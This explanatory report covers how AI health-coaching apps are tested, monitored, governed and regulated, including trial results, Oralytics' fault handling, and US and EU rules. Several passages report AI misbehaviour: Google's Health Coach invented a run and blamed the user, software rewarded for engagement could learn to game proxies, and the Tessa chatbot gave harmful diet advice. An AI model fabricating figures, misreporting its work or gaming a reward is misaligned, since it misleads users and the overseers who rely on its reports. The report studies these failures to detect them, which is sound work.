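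A developer can also run the tool silently, so that it receives live data and records what it would have done but sends users no messages. A silent run can catch late sensor readings, missing log entries and a policy that would prompt one group far more than another, but it can't show how people would react to the messages.

### Micro-randomised trials

A micro-randomised trial repeatedly randomises whether each participant gets a prompt. In HeartSteps, an early example, the software checked five times a day for six weeks whether each participant was available, which excluded times when they were driving, already walking or offline. If they were available, it sent a suggestion with probability 0.6. The researchers then compared steps in the next 30 minutes with and without a suggestion. Because the suggestions were randomised, differences in mood, weather or motivation should balance out.

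Averaged over the six weeks, a suggestion added 35 steps to a typical half-hour count of 253, a 14% rise that fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The effect declined steeply during the study. A suggestion added 167 steps at the start, so a very short test could have reported a gain almost five times as large as the six-week average. Suggestions to take a walk had a larger effect, adding 59 steps on average and 271 at the start. Suggestions to break up long periods of sitting had no detectable effect.

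ConsultantLive's *Periodic Text Messages Can Improve Daily Activity During Cardiac Rehab* reports that tailored texts in the VALENTINE trial worked best early on, as in HeartSteps, and that their effect differed between devices. A trial therefore needs to last long enough for the novelty to wear off, and its report should give the effect by week.

These trials mostly measure proximal outcomes because they compare moments when a participant gets a prompt with moments when they don't. By the end, every participant has had a similar mix of both, so there is no unprompted group whose blood pressure could serve as a comparison. *Testing the Effects of App-Based Motivational Messages on Physical Activity*, a protocol for a trial in heart patients, states this limit. Its researchers can compare steps in the three hours after a message is or isn't sent. They can compare longer-term total steps and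 resting heart rate only between one phase of the study and the next, and a difference might reflect the season or a patient's recovery.

Qian (2025), in *Dynamic Causal Mediation Analysis for Intensive Longitudinal Data*, used the same data to estimate how one HeartSteps suggestion in the first five weeks affected a person's average daily steps in the sixth. The average effect through extra walking in the half hour after the suggestion was 25 steps a day (95% confidence interval −3 to 53), and the average effect through all other routes combined was 32 (−110 to 174). Neither is clearly different from zero.

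Results were better for the earliest suggestions, which added 73 steps a day in week six (26 to 120) through their effect on immediate walking. Qian takes this as a reason to concentrate support at the start. This is reasonable to test, but the 37 people studied were still receiving suggestions in week six, so the data cannot show whether a walking habit would last without the app.

A short measurement window also allows proxy gaming. A suggestion at three o'clock might persuade someone to take the walk they had planned for five. The step count for the next half hour would rise while the day's total stayed the same, and software rewarded for that count would learn to shift walks into the window. Researchers can check for this by also comparing steps over the rest of the day, although later prompts will make the result harder to interpret.

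When testing for bias, the number of participants matters more than the number of prompts. The 37 people in Qian's analysis were each available for about 80% of 210 decisions, which gives about 6,200 randomised moments, but a group making up a tenth of the sample would be only about four people. The trial helps with one aspect of opacity, because it can show in which situations prompts work even when the rule that sends them is unreadable.

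### A conventional trial with 368 adults

A conventional randomised trial assigns each person to one programme for the whole study, so later health outcomes can be compared between programmes. Such trials are rare for AI tools that change health behaviour. *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*, a systematic review, included 11 studies, only one of which was a randomised trial. That trial compared Sweetch with human coaches.

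*An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program* (Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues, 2025) compared 183 adults with prediabetes who were referred to the Sweetch app with 185 who were referred to a year-long programme led by human coaches. The main outcome was the composite of weight loss, activity and HbA1c described earlier.

| | AI-led programme | Human-led programme |
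|---|---|---|
| Started the programme | 93.4% | 82.7% |
| Completed it | 63.9% | 50.3% |
| Reached the main outcome | 31.7% (58 of 183) | 31.9% (59 of 185) |

This was a noninferiority trial, which tests whether a new treatment is worse than the existing one by more than a margin fixed in advance, in this case 15 percentage points. The difference was 0.2 points in favour of the human coaches. The one-sided 95% confidence limit put the app at most 8.2 points behind, well within the margin, so the app met the standard for noninferiority.

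The 15-point margin was generous. Abusamaan, Ballreich and colleagues (2024) calculated the sample size in the trial's protocol, *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence vs. human coaching in diabetes prevention*, as if half of each group would succeed. They expected 30% to 40%, but chose 50% because it requires the most participants. When about 32% succeed with human coaches, an app could meet the 15-point margin by helping only 17%, roughly half as many. The actual limit of 8.2 points is more reassuring, since it corresponds to a success rate of about 24% with the app.

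The comparison also depends on how well the human programme worked. There was no untreated group, and only half of those referred to human coaches finished. Some people's HbA1c may also fall by 0.2 points by chance. These chance successes occur in both groups and can make two programmes look more alike than they are.

More people started and finished the AI-led programme than the human-led one, but no more of them reached the health target. The completion rates, reported in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025), are also based on different criteria. Under the protocol, people in the human-led programme had to attend at least eight sessions in the first six months, while app users had to engage with the app in at least eight weeks of that period. Both groups also had to remain involved for at least nine months.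 Opening an app is easier than attending a class. A developer who judged the two programmes by completion would have concluded that the app was better.

Separate measurement matters because an app's own figures can improve when behaviour does not. Sweetch reads activity from a phone or watch and lets users type in workouts such as Pilates. If its messages had taught people to record more workouts without doing more, the app's figures would have improved, and software that learned from them would have sent more of those messages. The trial's separate wrist monitors would have shown no change, and extra logging could not have altered the weight and blood measurements, which research staff took themselves. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine, the companies and organisations that ran the programmes did not analyse the data.

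This protection has limits. Participants wore the monitor for one week a month and knew when they were wearing it, so they could have been more active in those weeks. They and the research coordinators also knew which programme each person had joined. Weight and HbA1c are harder to change just for a measurement. But they are markers of risk, and the trial was too short to show whether fewer app users developed diabetes over the following decade.

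The trial's participants were volunteers, and nearly half joined after receiving a message through their hospital's patient portal. They had to read English and own a fairly recent smartphone. The trial excluded people with eating disorders, alcohol or drug misuse, or major psychiatric illness. This was a sensible precaution, but it means the trial provides no evidence about how a weight-loss app affects people with bulimia who download it. The team says it still needs to study underserved patients who lack the time or resources for ordinary programmes.

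The trial also does not show what the learning algorithm contributed. People in the AI group received a digital scale, activity tracking and lessons as well as personalised notifications, and Lalani and colleagues say the benefit of AI personalisation "remains uncertain". *Applications of artificial intelligence in personalized nutrition interventions* raises the same problem with a trial of AI-personalised diets, whose participants also had glucose monitors and feedback from an app. The app updates during the Sweetch trial add to the uncertainty.

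A better design for this question adds the learning in a separate step. The low-salt diet trial described in *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* first assigns people to the app alone or to the app with prompts, which go out on 80% of arrivals at a grocery store or restaurant. After two months, the trial randomises the prompted group again. Half continue as before, and the others get prompts from software that learns when they are likely to open the app.

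Comparing those two halves isolates the effect of the learning. The trial's main outcome is salt intake, while the software is rewarded for app openings. If the learning version produces more openings but no further reduction in salt intake, the researchers will know that openings are failing as a proxy for eating less salt. They would still need the tool's records to find out which of its decisions were responsible.

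### How many people a trial needs

Someone planning such a trial must first decide how small a difference is worth detecting. For an average such as HbA1c, a common rule of thumb gives the number of people in each arm:

people per arm ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

This gives an 80% chance (80% power) of detecting the difference if it is real, at the usual 5% significance level. The 151 people in the Sweetch analysis by Lalani and colleagues had a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points in HbA1c at the start. To detect a difference of 0.1 points between two programmes, a trial needs:

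16 × (0.3 ÷ 0.1)² = 16 × 9 = 144 people per arm

A difference of 0.1 is realistic, if slightly optimistic. *Artificial intelligence in prediabetes care* describes a trial of an automated programme called Alive-PD, in which HbA1c fell by 0.26 points, compared with 0.18 under usual care. The personalised-diet trial also found a gap of 0.08 points. Detecting a gap of 0.08 requires 225 people per arm, or 300 per arm at enrolment if a quarter drop out, as the Sweetch protocol allowed for. The number needed could be lower or higher, because the calculation uses the spread in people's HbA1c at the start, 0.3, and their changes over a year may vary by a different amount.

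Checking for bias takes far more people. To test whether the tool works for a group that makes up 10% of users, the trial still needs 144 members of that group in each arm. If it recruits from all users in proportion, that means 1,440 people per arm. Showing that the group benefits by 0.1 points less than everyone else takes about 1,600 per arm, because the estimate for everyone else is uncertain too. If the shortfall is only 0.05 points, the trial needs about 6,400 per arm.

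The Sweetch trial had about 184 people per arm, so a group making up a tenth of participants would have had about 18 members in each. With that few people, a trial can reliably detect only differences of about 0.28 points or more, more than three times the gap in either of the diabetes trials above. It would therefore almost certainly show no significant difference between groups, even if the tool did nothing for the smaller one.

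Developers can test the tool with far fewer people by recruiting the group deliberately. A separate trial with 144 members of the group in each arm needs 288 people, while a trial that enrols them in proportion to their numbers needs 2,880.

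## Monitoring the tool in use

A trial tests a tool as it was at the time, on the people who took part. After release, different people sign up, device makers change their sensors, and a learning tool keeps revising its rules. Trella and colleagues point out that researchers can fully validate a learning algorithm only once its trial has finished. A product on sale has no such end point, so its developers have to check it while it runs.

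### How the Oralytics team monitored its software

*Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) describes the Oralytics system in enough detail for another team to copy it. The system limits what the software may do, provides fallbacks for when it fails, and sorts faults by urgency.

The probability of sending each prompt had to stay between 0.2 and 0.8. The team also treated a week in which the software prompted someone on all 14 occasions, or on none, as a possible fault. Even at the maximum probability of 0.8, chance would produce 14 prompts in a row in only 0.8¹⁴ ≈ 4.4% of weeks, so such a run is worth investigating. But this check is loose, because it would not have flagged a week with 13 prompts out of 14.

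MiWaves, the cannabis app, had a stricter limit. Its alert was set to go off when someone received messages on more than 80% of a week's occasions, or at least 12 of 14. If a person's probability of getting a message stayed at the maximum of 0.8, the alert would go off by chance in about 45% of weeks. It never did, so the software probably kept few people near that maximum for long.

Oralytics had three fallbacks:

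1. If a phone could not get a new schedule, it used the last one it had received.
2. If the software could not build a schedule, it gave every prompt a 50% chance.
3. If data were missing or garbled, the software stored the record but left it out of the weekly update.

The schedule was less personalised for days further ahead. For the current day, the software used the person's latest data. For the rest of the first two weeks, it used their last known brushing score and assumed that they would not open the app. After that, every prompt had a 50% chance of being sent, so someone who stopped opening the app stopped getting personalised prompts within two weeks.

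If an app that suggests exercise to people with heart disease stops receiving data, suggesting nothing until the data return would be safer than deciding by coin toss.

The team sorted faults into three levels:

| Level | What is at stake | Examples | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Participants' experience or the usefulness of the data | Far too many prompts, or a failure to save data | Engineers act at once |
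| Yellow | The software's ability to learn or personalise | Empty sensor data, or a failed weekly update | A fallback takes over while engineers find the cause |
| Green | The accuracy of later analysis | A crash that engineers have already fixed | Staff record the time, the people affected and the repair |

Fallbacks turn many red faults into yellow ones, so a crash that would have left people with no prompts leaves them with less personal prompts for a while. The design called for automatic emails about red and yellow faults, but the Oralytics team ran short of development time, so staff checked for red faults by hand. MiWaves automated those checks.

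### What the checks caught and missed

The Oralytics software crashed in November 2023 and again in January 2024. The first crash affected 23 participants and the second affected 24, each for two days, during which their phones used saved schedules. The software also lost contact with its own database three times, and seven participants got prompts with a 50% probability instead. The engineers had not found the cause when they published their account.

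On two other occasions, the software could not get a participant's record of app use. The first time, more people had joined the trial, so the software was sending more requests per minute than the system's central coordinating program would accept, and that program began returning empty replies. An automatic check could not read one of these replies and emailed the engineers, who found a way to make fewer requests.

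These faults affected about 109 of the trial's 5,530 participant-days, or 2%, based on the dates and numbers that Trella and colleagues published. The fallbacks kept prompts going throughout, which is good evidence that they were worth building.

The central program timed out before the software had finished everyone's schedule, and it sent some phones an empty one. The algorithm had worked correctly, so checks on it found nothing wrong. Staff, not an automatic alert, discovered the fault when they saw on a dashboard that only a few participants had prompts scheduled. Engineers fixed it the next working day. A monitoring system should therefore count the prompts that reach phones as well as those the software chooses.

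On the first day of MiWaves, the algorithm gave some participants decisions meant for others, because the trial team had removed some fraudulent sign-ups without passing the change to the algorithm. Limits on probabilities cannot detect this kind of fault, because a probability can be within range and still be assigned to the wrong person. The engineers corrected the fault within a day.

The largest loss in Oralytics came from an engineering fault that saved the records of 7 of the 79 participants (9%) incorrectly, making the data from 980 decisions unusable. A team can catch such errors early by comparing a few saved records each day with the toothbrush's or phone's own data. Checking only that the database has saved something would miss them. The team should also look at whose data is missing, because a fault that affected only one model of phone could remove mostly poorer participants.

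These checks are all for software faults, and none would detect a badly chosen reward. MiWaves, for example, rewarded engagement as a proxy for using less cannabis. Participants reported their cannabis use in the app, and the software used those reports to decide when to send messages. But the red alerts covered message counts, probabilities and the computer's memory, so none would have gone off if engagement had risen while cannabis use stayed the same.

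### An audit in which app use rises but blood pressure does not fall

To detect proxy gaming, a company has to compare the proxy with an outcome that the software neither sees nor influences through its own records. It should measure that outcome in a random sample of users, because people who volunteer for a check-up are often doing well. It also needs to keep a randomly chosen comparison group on a simple fixed rule after everyone else gets the learning version.

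Suppose an app for people with high blood pressure has 20,000 users, and its software is rewarded each time someone opens the app. The company keeps 2,000 users on a fixed evening reminder. It posts blood pressure cuffs to 800 randomly chosen people in this group and 800 among the other 18,000, and asks for readings at the start and after six months. In each group, 600 people send both readings.

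| | Learning version | Fixed reminder |
|---|---|---|
| App openings a week at the start | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| App openings a week after six months | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| Average change in systolic pressure (the upper number) | −1.1 mmHg | −1.0 mmHg |

On the company's usual dashboard, which shows only openings, the learning version looks like a clear success. For blood pressure, its advantage is 0.1 mmHg. If people's changes have a standard deviation of 12, the 95% confidence interval is:

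0.1 ± 1.96 × 12 × √(1/600 + 1/600) = 0.1 ± 1.4

The learning version could therefore be up to 1.5 mmHg better than the fixed reminder or up to 1.3 mmHg worse. Before the audit, the company had decided that the smallest worthwhile benefit was an extra fall of 2 mmHg. The result rules out a benefit that large, so the company stops rewarding openings and moves everyone to the fixed reminder. It then tests a different reward, such as tablets taken on time, in a small group.

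The decision would be harder with only 100 people in each group. The interval would run from 3.4 mmHg better to 3.2 mmHg worse, which rules out neither a worthwhile benefit nor a real harm. The company should then measure more people, not keep the learning version merely because users open it more.

The audit also can't show whether the app as a whole works, because both groups had it. Blood pressure fell by about 1 mmHg in each group, but this could reflect the season or people's tendency to sign up when their blood pressure is unusually high.

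Nobody knows which version is better until someone has measured the outcome, so putting 2,000 users in a comparison group does not knowingly deny them the better one. In this example, the group lost nothing. The company can also keep the group small and end the comparison once a benefit is clear, though it would need a new comparison after a major update.

### Subgroups, silence, drift and overrides

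An average close to zero can hide harm to some users. Suppose 150 of the 600 people in each group are over 70. Their blood pressure ends up 3 mmHg higher with the learning version than with the fixed reminder, while younger users' blood pressure ends up 1.1 mmHg lower. The confidence interval for the older users' increase runs from 0.3 to 5.7 mmHg, so the harm may be real.

The result may also be due to chance. If the company compares six separate groups and the version makes no difference in any of them, there is about a 26% chance that at least one comparison will look statistically significant. Moving the older users to the fixed reminder has little downside, so the company can do it now and then check the result in a new sample.

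The 200 people in each group who did not send both readings also need attention, since some may have stopped because the app was harming them. Suppose a running app asks 1,000 users each month whether they have been injured. Of the 900 who reply, 9 (1%) say yes. If a fifth of the 100 who don't reply have also been injured, the true rate is 29 in 1,000, or almost 3%. Phoning a random 50 of those who didn't reply would give the company a rough idea of which rate is closer to the truth.

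Missing data can also be mistaken for behaviour. Oralytics recorded no brushing at 47.7% of its decision points. In many of those cases the person probably did not brush, but Ghosh and colleagues report that the toothbrush had no storage of its own, so a failed connection could lose a session permanently. A tool that records every missing session as zero may send more prompts to someone who brushes well but has poor Wi-Fi.

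Drift is change over time in users, data or behaviour that makes a tool's learned rules less valid. Software that still chooses partly at random gives its developers a convenient test for it, because they can compare prompted and unprompted occasions every month and see whether the effect of a prompt is shrinking. The test needs plenty of data. In Oralytics, a person's brushing time varied between sessions with a standard deviation of about 62 seconds. If 50 people supply a week of data and get prompts half the time, the standard error of the estimated effect is:

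2 × 62 ÷ √700 ≈ 4.7 seconds

A team with that little data could not tell whether the effect had dropped from 10 seconds to 5. With 5,000 users, the standard error would fall to about 0.5 seconds, and the drop would be obvious.

A tool's measured effect can fall for several reasons, and each should leave a different pattern in the data. If users are tiring of the prompts, the decline should be steepest among those who have received the most. If the tool is now attracting different users, the effect should hold up among those who joined earlier. If a device maker has altered its step counter, step counts will jump at the same update for everyone with that device, including people who got no prompts. Developers can confirm a sensor change by having a few people wear an updated device and an older one at the same time.

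Developers should also record every override, which is any case where a person rejects or replaces the tool's proposal. For example, a user may turn off evening messages, or a human coach may swap a run for a swim. If coaches change 4% of all plans but 30% of the plans for people with knee pain, the tool probably lacks a rule about knees. The coaches' corrections may also explain why those people are doing well, so results from a clinic with coaches may not apply to users who have only the app.

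A very low override rate is harder to interpret, because the plans may be good or the coaches may be approving them without reading them. The company can find out by inserting a few plainly unsuitable test plans for invented patients and counting how many the coaches reject. Overrides are useful only if the decision log described earlier includes both the original proposal and the reason for the change.

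### Complaints about Google's Health Coach

Companies that sell health apps rarely publish audits of this kind, so outsiders rely mostly on journalists and users. Both commented extensively on Google's Health Coach in 2026.

Some complaints were about invented data. The OECD's *Google AI Health Coach Fabricates Fitness Data, Undermining Trust* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records that the coach made up an 8.4 km run before its official launch and then blamed the user for missing data. Android Authority's *Google's AI-powered Health Coach is doing exactly what you feared it would* (2026) also reports an invented workout, possibly the same one.

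In August, TechRadar's *‘Nonstop lies from the AI’* gave more examples, including users whose walking or laundry folding was recorded as swimming. Another user received an analysis of their exercise form, although their tracker cannot measure form. Google Health, the app that contains the coach, recorded someone as asleep while their tracker was off their wrist.

Patel and Thng wrote in 2025 that the coach checks that recent data are available before it answers such questions. The complaints suggest that this check sometimes fails, or that errors arise after it.

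Other users objected to the advice, including, as Blake reported, the suggestion to give up a dog. *Here's Why The Fitbit Air's AI Coach Is The Feature Users Dislike* (Stinson, 2026) quotes a Reddit user who called the AI coach's long messages "either obvious, outdated or just not useful".

Food tracking was another problem. In TechRadar's *‘This is a neverending fight’*, a user reported that the app greatly overestimated the calories in eggs, underestimated those in Greek yogurt, and had wrong nutrition facts in its food database. These errors matter more for someone who adjusts insulin to their meals than for someone mildly curious about their diet.

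Google did respond to many of the complaints:

- **May.** The company announced a fix for Pixel Watches that reported too many calories burned, and promised fewer irrelevant replies from the coach, according to Android Authority.
- **August.** An update allowed users to hide the coach, as TechRadar's *The latest Google Health update lets you hide the AI Coach* reported.
- **October.** A patch addressed problems with the coach's memory, customisation and communication, and Google promised further improvements, according to Stinson.
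- **November.** Google said it was looking into why skin temperature and heart rate variability had vanished from the app for some users, according to Davies (2026), in *Google Health isn’t showing Fitbit users their daily vitals*.

TechRadar asked Google in August whether the app was inventing workouts, but Google had not replied by the time the article appeared. Opinions of the fixes were mixed. In *I've used Google Health for 2 months. Here's what I love*, Bhatia (2026) found the app much improved but complained that its AI remembered too much and gave users too little control over their data. Stinson reported that some users were still dissatisfied at the end of November.

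Google says it built the coach around safety, helpfulness, accuracy, relevance and personalisation, with advice from a panel of medical experts. These criteria are sensible, but a buyer cannot tell from the list how often the coach fails to meet them. Boxall (2026), in *I like Google Health's biggest features of 2026*, similarly complains that it is unclear how well the app's newer features work.

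### Sorting the complaints by type of failure

In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity, took down its chatbot Tessa after users reported that it had advised them to cut calories and weigh themselves regularly, which is dangerous advice for people with eating disorders. Researchers had designed Tessa to give scripted replies, but the company that ran it later added answers from generative AI. The charity said it had not known about the change, while the company said their contract covered it.

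| What went wrong | Most likely type | What would point to bias or proxy gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Invented runs and workouts | Plain error, made worse by opacity if users cannot trace a figure to its source | Inventions that mostly flatter users, after training on their approval |
| Laundry recorded as swimming | Sensor or software error | More errors for some groups, such as wheelchair users |
| Wrong calories for eggs and yogurt | Database or estimation error | Consistent errors for one cuisine |
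| Missing temperature readings | Software fault | Losses mainly on cheaper devices |
| Advice to give up a dog | Poor advice | A reward for completed workouts that ignored the rest of the user's life |
| Tessa's weight-loss advice | Harmful advice, and opacity if the charity did not know about the change | A reward for keeping users in conversation |

None of these reports demonstrates bias or proxy gaming, and most describe plain errors, which need different remedies. A new reward will not correct a food database, and recruiting more varied users will not stop a language model from reporting a run that never happened. The best defence against invented figures is a separate program that checks every number in a reply against the user's stored data and blocks the reply if any number does not match.

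Reports from users also can't show how common an error is. StefanieFitbit, a moderator on Fitbit's forum, wrote that Google had received feedback from more than 500,000 people who tried the coach before launch. If 1 in 1,000 of them saw an invented workout each month, about 500 people could post about it, and if 1 in 10 did, about 50,000 could. A journalist reading a busy Reddit thread might not be able to tell which rate was closer to the truth.

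Satisfied users have little reason to post, and several articles can draw on the same few threads. Another TechRadar review called the coach the best health-focused AI assistant its writer had used, but that is no better a guide to the error rate than the complaints are. Users are also more likely to report mistakes that are easy to spot. Anyone would notice a logged run they never took, but few would notice that the tool had recorded their lunch as 15% too low in calories, although the smaller error could do more harm if it happened every day.

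A company can measure how often the tool invents figures by checking a random sample of replies that contain a figure against users' records. If 12 of 1,000 such replies contain invented figures, the rate is 1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 2.1%. If none do, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 false replies a day from a coach that sends a million such replies daily.

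### Who can stop the tool

A company should decide before launch who can stop the tool and under what conditions, because anyone deciding later will be under pressure to wait for more evidence. The following plan is an example, and its thresholds would depend on the tool.

| Action | Who can order it | Trigger | What users get meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause one feature | Any clinician or engineer on duty | One credible report of serious harm, or prompts far outside the set limits | Fixed messages that a clinician has approved |
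| Roll back an update | The head of safety | Invented figures in clearly more than 0.5% of sampled replies, or a worse health outcome than in the comparison group | The previous version |
| Replace the reward | Reviewers outside the product team | An audit that rules out a worthwhile benefit | The fixed rule used in the comparison group |
| Withdraw the tool | The company's board, or the organisation that offers the tool to patients | Serious harm that returns after a repair, or that nobody can explain | Human support, or details of where to find it |

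In the Oralytics trial, it was enough for staff to contact the engineers. But where advice could injure someone, the person who spots the problem should be able to pause the feature without asking permission. Restarting it should require a second person to agree that the team has found and fixed the cause. Neither person should have a bonus that depends on app use.

Pausing also has risks, since switching off an entire app that reminds people to take their medicine could cause missed doses. Each feature therefore needs its own safe state. For example, a coach that starts giving dangerous diet advice can stop discussing food while its medicine reminders continue.

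A rollback works only if the company has kept a previous version that still runs, as OpenAI had when it withdrew its GPT-4o update. If a tool keeps learning while in use, engineers have to restore the old weights as well as the old code, and remove any faulty data before the software learns again. When the computer running MiWaves ran out of memory during a daily update, the software automatically restarted with the weights from before the crash and updated them successfully the next day.

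Triggers also need to allow for chance. If a company tests each week's new data at the usual 5% significance level, it has a 93% chance of at least one alarm in a year even if nothing is wrong. Staff who get many false alarms may start to ignore them. For slow measures such as blood pressure, it is better to schedule two or three audits a year and use a stricter threshold at each. After a report of serious harm, the company should not wait for statistics before pausing the tool, because a pause of a few days usually does much less harm than a second injury.

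Clinical trials often have a data and safety monitoring board, which oversees participants' safety and data quality. A company could give a similar outside group its audit results and the power to order a pause. This would help most when the audit finds a problem but the commercial figures look good. In the blood pressure example, a product manager would see a 40% rise in app openings and might reasonably want to continue.

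Organisations that offer someone else's tool need a contract that lets them monitor and pause it. The charity that offered the Tessa chatbot could take it down because the chatbot ran through the charity's own service. A clinic that recommends a commercial AI coach can stop recommending it, but cannot switch it off for patients who already use it. The clinic's contract should require the company to give notice of any change to the model or the reward it optimises, share audit results by subgroup, and pause the tool for the clinic's patients on request.

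## Meeting legal duties and payment rules

The law can impose duties on every company that sells a tool, not just those whose contracts give a clinic the right to see their audit results. In the United States and the European Union, most of those duties begin only when a company claims that its tool diagnoses, treats or prevents a disease. The same software can therefore face very different rules depending on how its maker describes it. Payment schemes also matter because they determine which results earn money.

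### A sleep and exercise coach under US law

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. Since 2016, US law has excluded software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle. To qualify under FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a policy issued on 6 January, a product must be for general wellness only and pose a low risk to safety.

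Suppose a company sells a coaching app that reads sleep, steps and heart rate from a watch, then suggests a bedtime and a daily walk. The company could advertise the same software in several ways.

| Claim | Likely status |
|---|---|
| It tracks your sleep and helps you get fitter | General wellness |
| It promotes good sleep habits, which, as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help reduce the risk of type 2 diabetes | General wellness, because experts widely accept the link and the wording is cautious |
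| It treats insomnia | Medical device |

With either of the first two claims, FDA does not intend to check whether the coach meets the rules for devices, which cover review before sale, labelling, manufacturing quality and injury reporting. The agency adds that falling under its wellness policy does not show that a product is safe or effective, so a buyer cannot take it as evidence that a coach works.

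If the company says the coach treats insomnia, it will normally need the FDA's permission to sell it, as the makers of the insomnia app Somryst did in 2020. It will also need evidence for the claim and a quality control system, and will have to report deaths and serious injuries that the coach may have caused or contributed to, generally within 30 days. The wellness version could recommend a dangerous run to someone with a heart condition without triggering that reporting duty.

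The coach's output can also change its regulatory status. For products that estimate body measurements such as blood pressure, the policy prohibits diagnostic thresholds and treatment guidance in the advertising, screens or functions. The product may suggest seeing a professional, but it may not name a disease or call a reading abnormal. A chat coach could break these rules in a single reply to a user who asks why their heart rate has been high all week.

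Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) warns that the revision introduces ambiguities. For example, the policy permits a claim about living well with type 2 diabetes but lists references to specific diseases among the features that disqualify a product. That list may apply only to products that estimate body measurements, but many coaches do this.

The policy does little about bias. It requires companies to validate readings that resemble clinical ones, such as blood pressure, but does not require separate results by skin tone or walking speed. FDA accepts that exercise trackers may be inaccurate but still leaves them outside device regulation. The policy also does not address what the software optimises.

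Opacity matters more in FDA's separate policy on software that advises clinicians. Faegre Drinker (2026) warns that the more of a "black box" such software is to clinicians, the greater the risk that FDA will call it a device. That gives makers of clinical software a reason to explain the software's advice, but it doesn't help someone who uses a consumer AI coach at home.

A coaching app that a drug company offers alongside a prescription medicine faces further rules. On 20 October 2026, the FDA issued final guidance on how companies can develop, distribute and label such apps (FDA, 2026). The apps can include dose reminders and health coaching tools, according to RAPS's *FDA finalizes guidance on prescription drug apps*.

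### Updates after FDA has authorised a tool

A device that revises its rules every week, as Oralytics did, would be hard to sell if each significant change needed a new application. FDA therefore lets a company submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025).

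The plan has three parts, which officials explained in a webinar, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025). For the insomnia coach, they might look like this:

1. **Description of modifications.** Each week, the software may change how it chooses between three kinds of bedtime message.
2. **Modification protocol.** The company tests the new version on data from users it did not train on. It releases the version only if predicted sleep is within 30 minutes of actual sleep, on average, in every age group.
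3. **Impact assessment.** The new version might suit shift workers badly, so the company also tests it on them.

If an update follows the plan, the company records it and needs no new application. Changing the reward from hours of sleep to days of app use would fall outside the plan, so the company would have to assess whether it needed a new application. FDA expects that it usually would need one.

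National Law Review's *FDA Releases Long-Anticipated Guidance* explains that the plan is optional and can cover software that updates itself. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) includes representative data and steps to reduce bias among the things a plan should address. The plan also makes changes less opaque, at least to FDA. But it prevents proxy gaming only if the company chooses a test whose result depends on health. The invented coach above, for example, could predict sleep perfectly without improving it.

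FDA has also drafted broader guidance on AI devices over their whole life cycle, which it listed as a lower priority to finalise in fiscal 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI guidance is on the agenda again for fiscal 2027. Developers should check whether the draft is final before relying on it.

### What FDA is considering for chatbots

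By November 2025, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, but none that used generative AI for mental health, according to its *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). At the committee's meeting, the agency asked its outside advisers about a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe for major depression.

Their advice addressed proxies directly. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records their view that the relationship between engagement, adherence, symptoms and outcomes "may not be well understood" and that characterising it will be important. They also wanted trial participants to resemble real patients, and analyses to include false negatives, which for such a chatbot would include missed crises. They said labels should explain how the makers showed that the device works, and several advisers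 wanted labels to include information about the underlying model. This is good advice, but it does not bind FDA or any company.

In August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI medical devices. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the agency's proposal to judge risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. An AI coach that displays a sleep trend would rank low on both, while one that tells a patient with insomnia to spend only five hours a night in bed would rank higher. The discussion paper also raises the problems of chatbots becoming more directive as a conversation continues and of devices changing when another company updates the underlying model.

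In *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, observes that the agency has been reluctant to make this trade and may need new legal powers for the monitoring. FDA's paper changes no rules and states that it is neither draft nor final guidance. The comment period closed on 19 October, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that FDA received more than 500 comments, which gave competing advice.

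### Advertising and state laws

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including by companies that sell wellness apps. A company needs sound scientific evidence for the health benefits it advertises. In 2016, the maker of the Lumosity brain-training games paid $2 million to settle FTC charges that it had claimed benefits, such as protection against memory loss, without adequate evidence.

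This rule can expose a bad proxy. If the company advertises that the sleep coach improves heart health, evidence that people open the app every day will not support the claim. But the company can avoid the problem by advertising only that users love the app. The FTC's authority over deception also does not require a company to test its product on every group of users, unless its advertising misleads people about whom the product helps.

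Several states, including Illinois, have gone further on mental health (Covington, *FDA to Convene Advisory Committee Meeting on GenAI Mental Health Devices*, 2025). The Illinois law of August 2025 bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, and prohibits AI from making therapeutic decisions on its own. An AI coach marketed as treating insomnia with cognitive behavioural therapy could fall under that ban, while one that only suggests bedtimes probably would not. Utah requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and restricts advertising in their conversations.

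California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to disclose that the chatbot is AI if users could mistake it for a person. The law could be relevant to an AI health coach that users treat as a friend. The bill originally addressed engagement more directly, with a provision against unpredictable rewards that encourage heavy use, but legislators removed it.

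### European, British and international rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation makes a similar distinction. Software for lifestyle and well-being is not a medical device, but software that its maker intends to treat insomnia is. If the software provides information for treatment decisions, an independent body normally has to assess it before sale. The maker must evaluate clinical evidence. It must also report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner after a death or a serious threat to public health. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to this regulation, so makers should check the current text.

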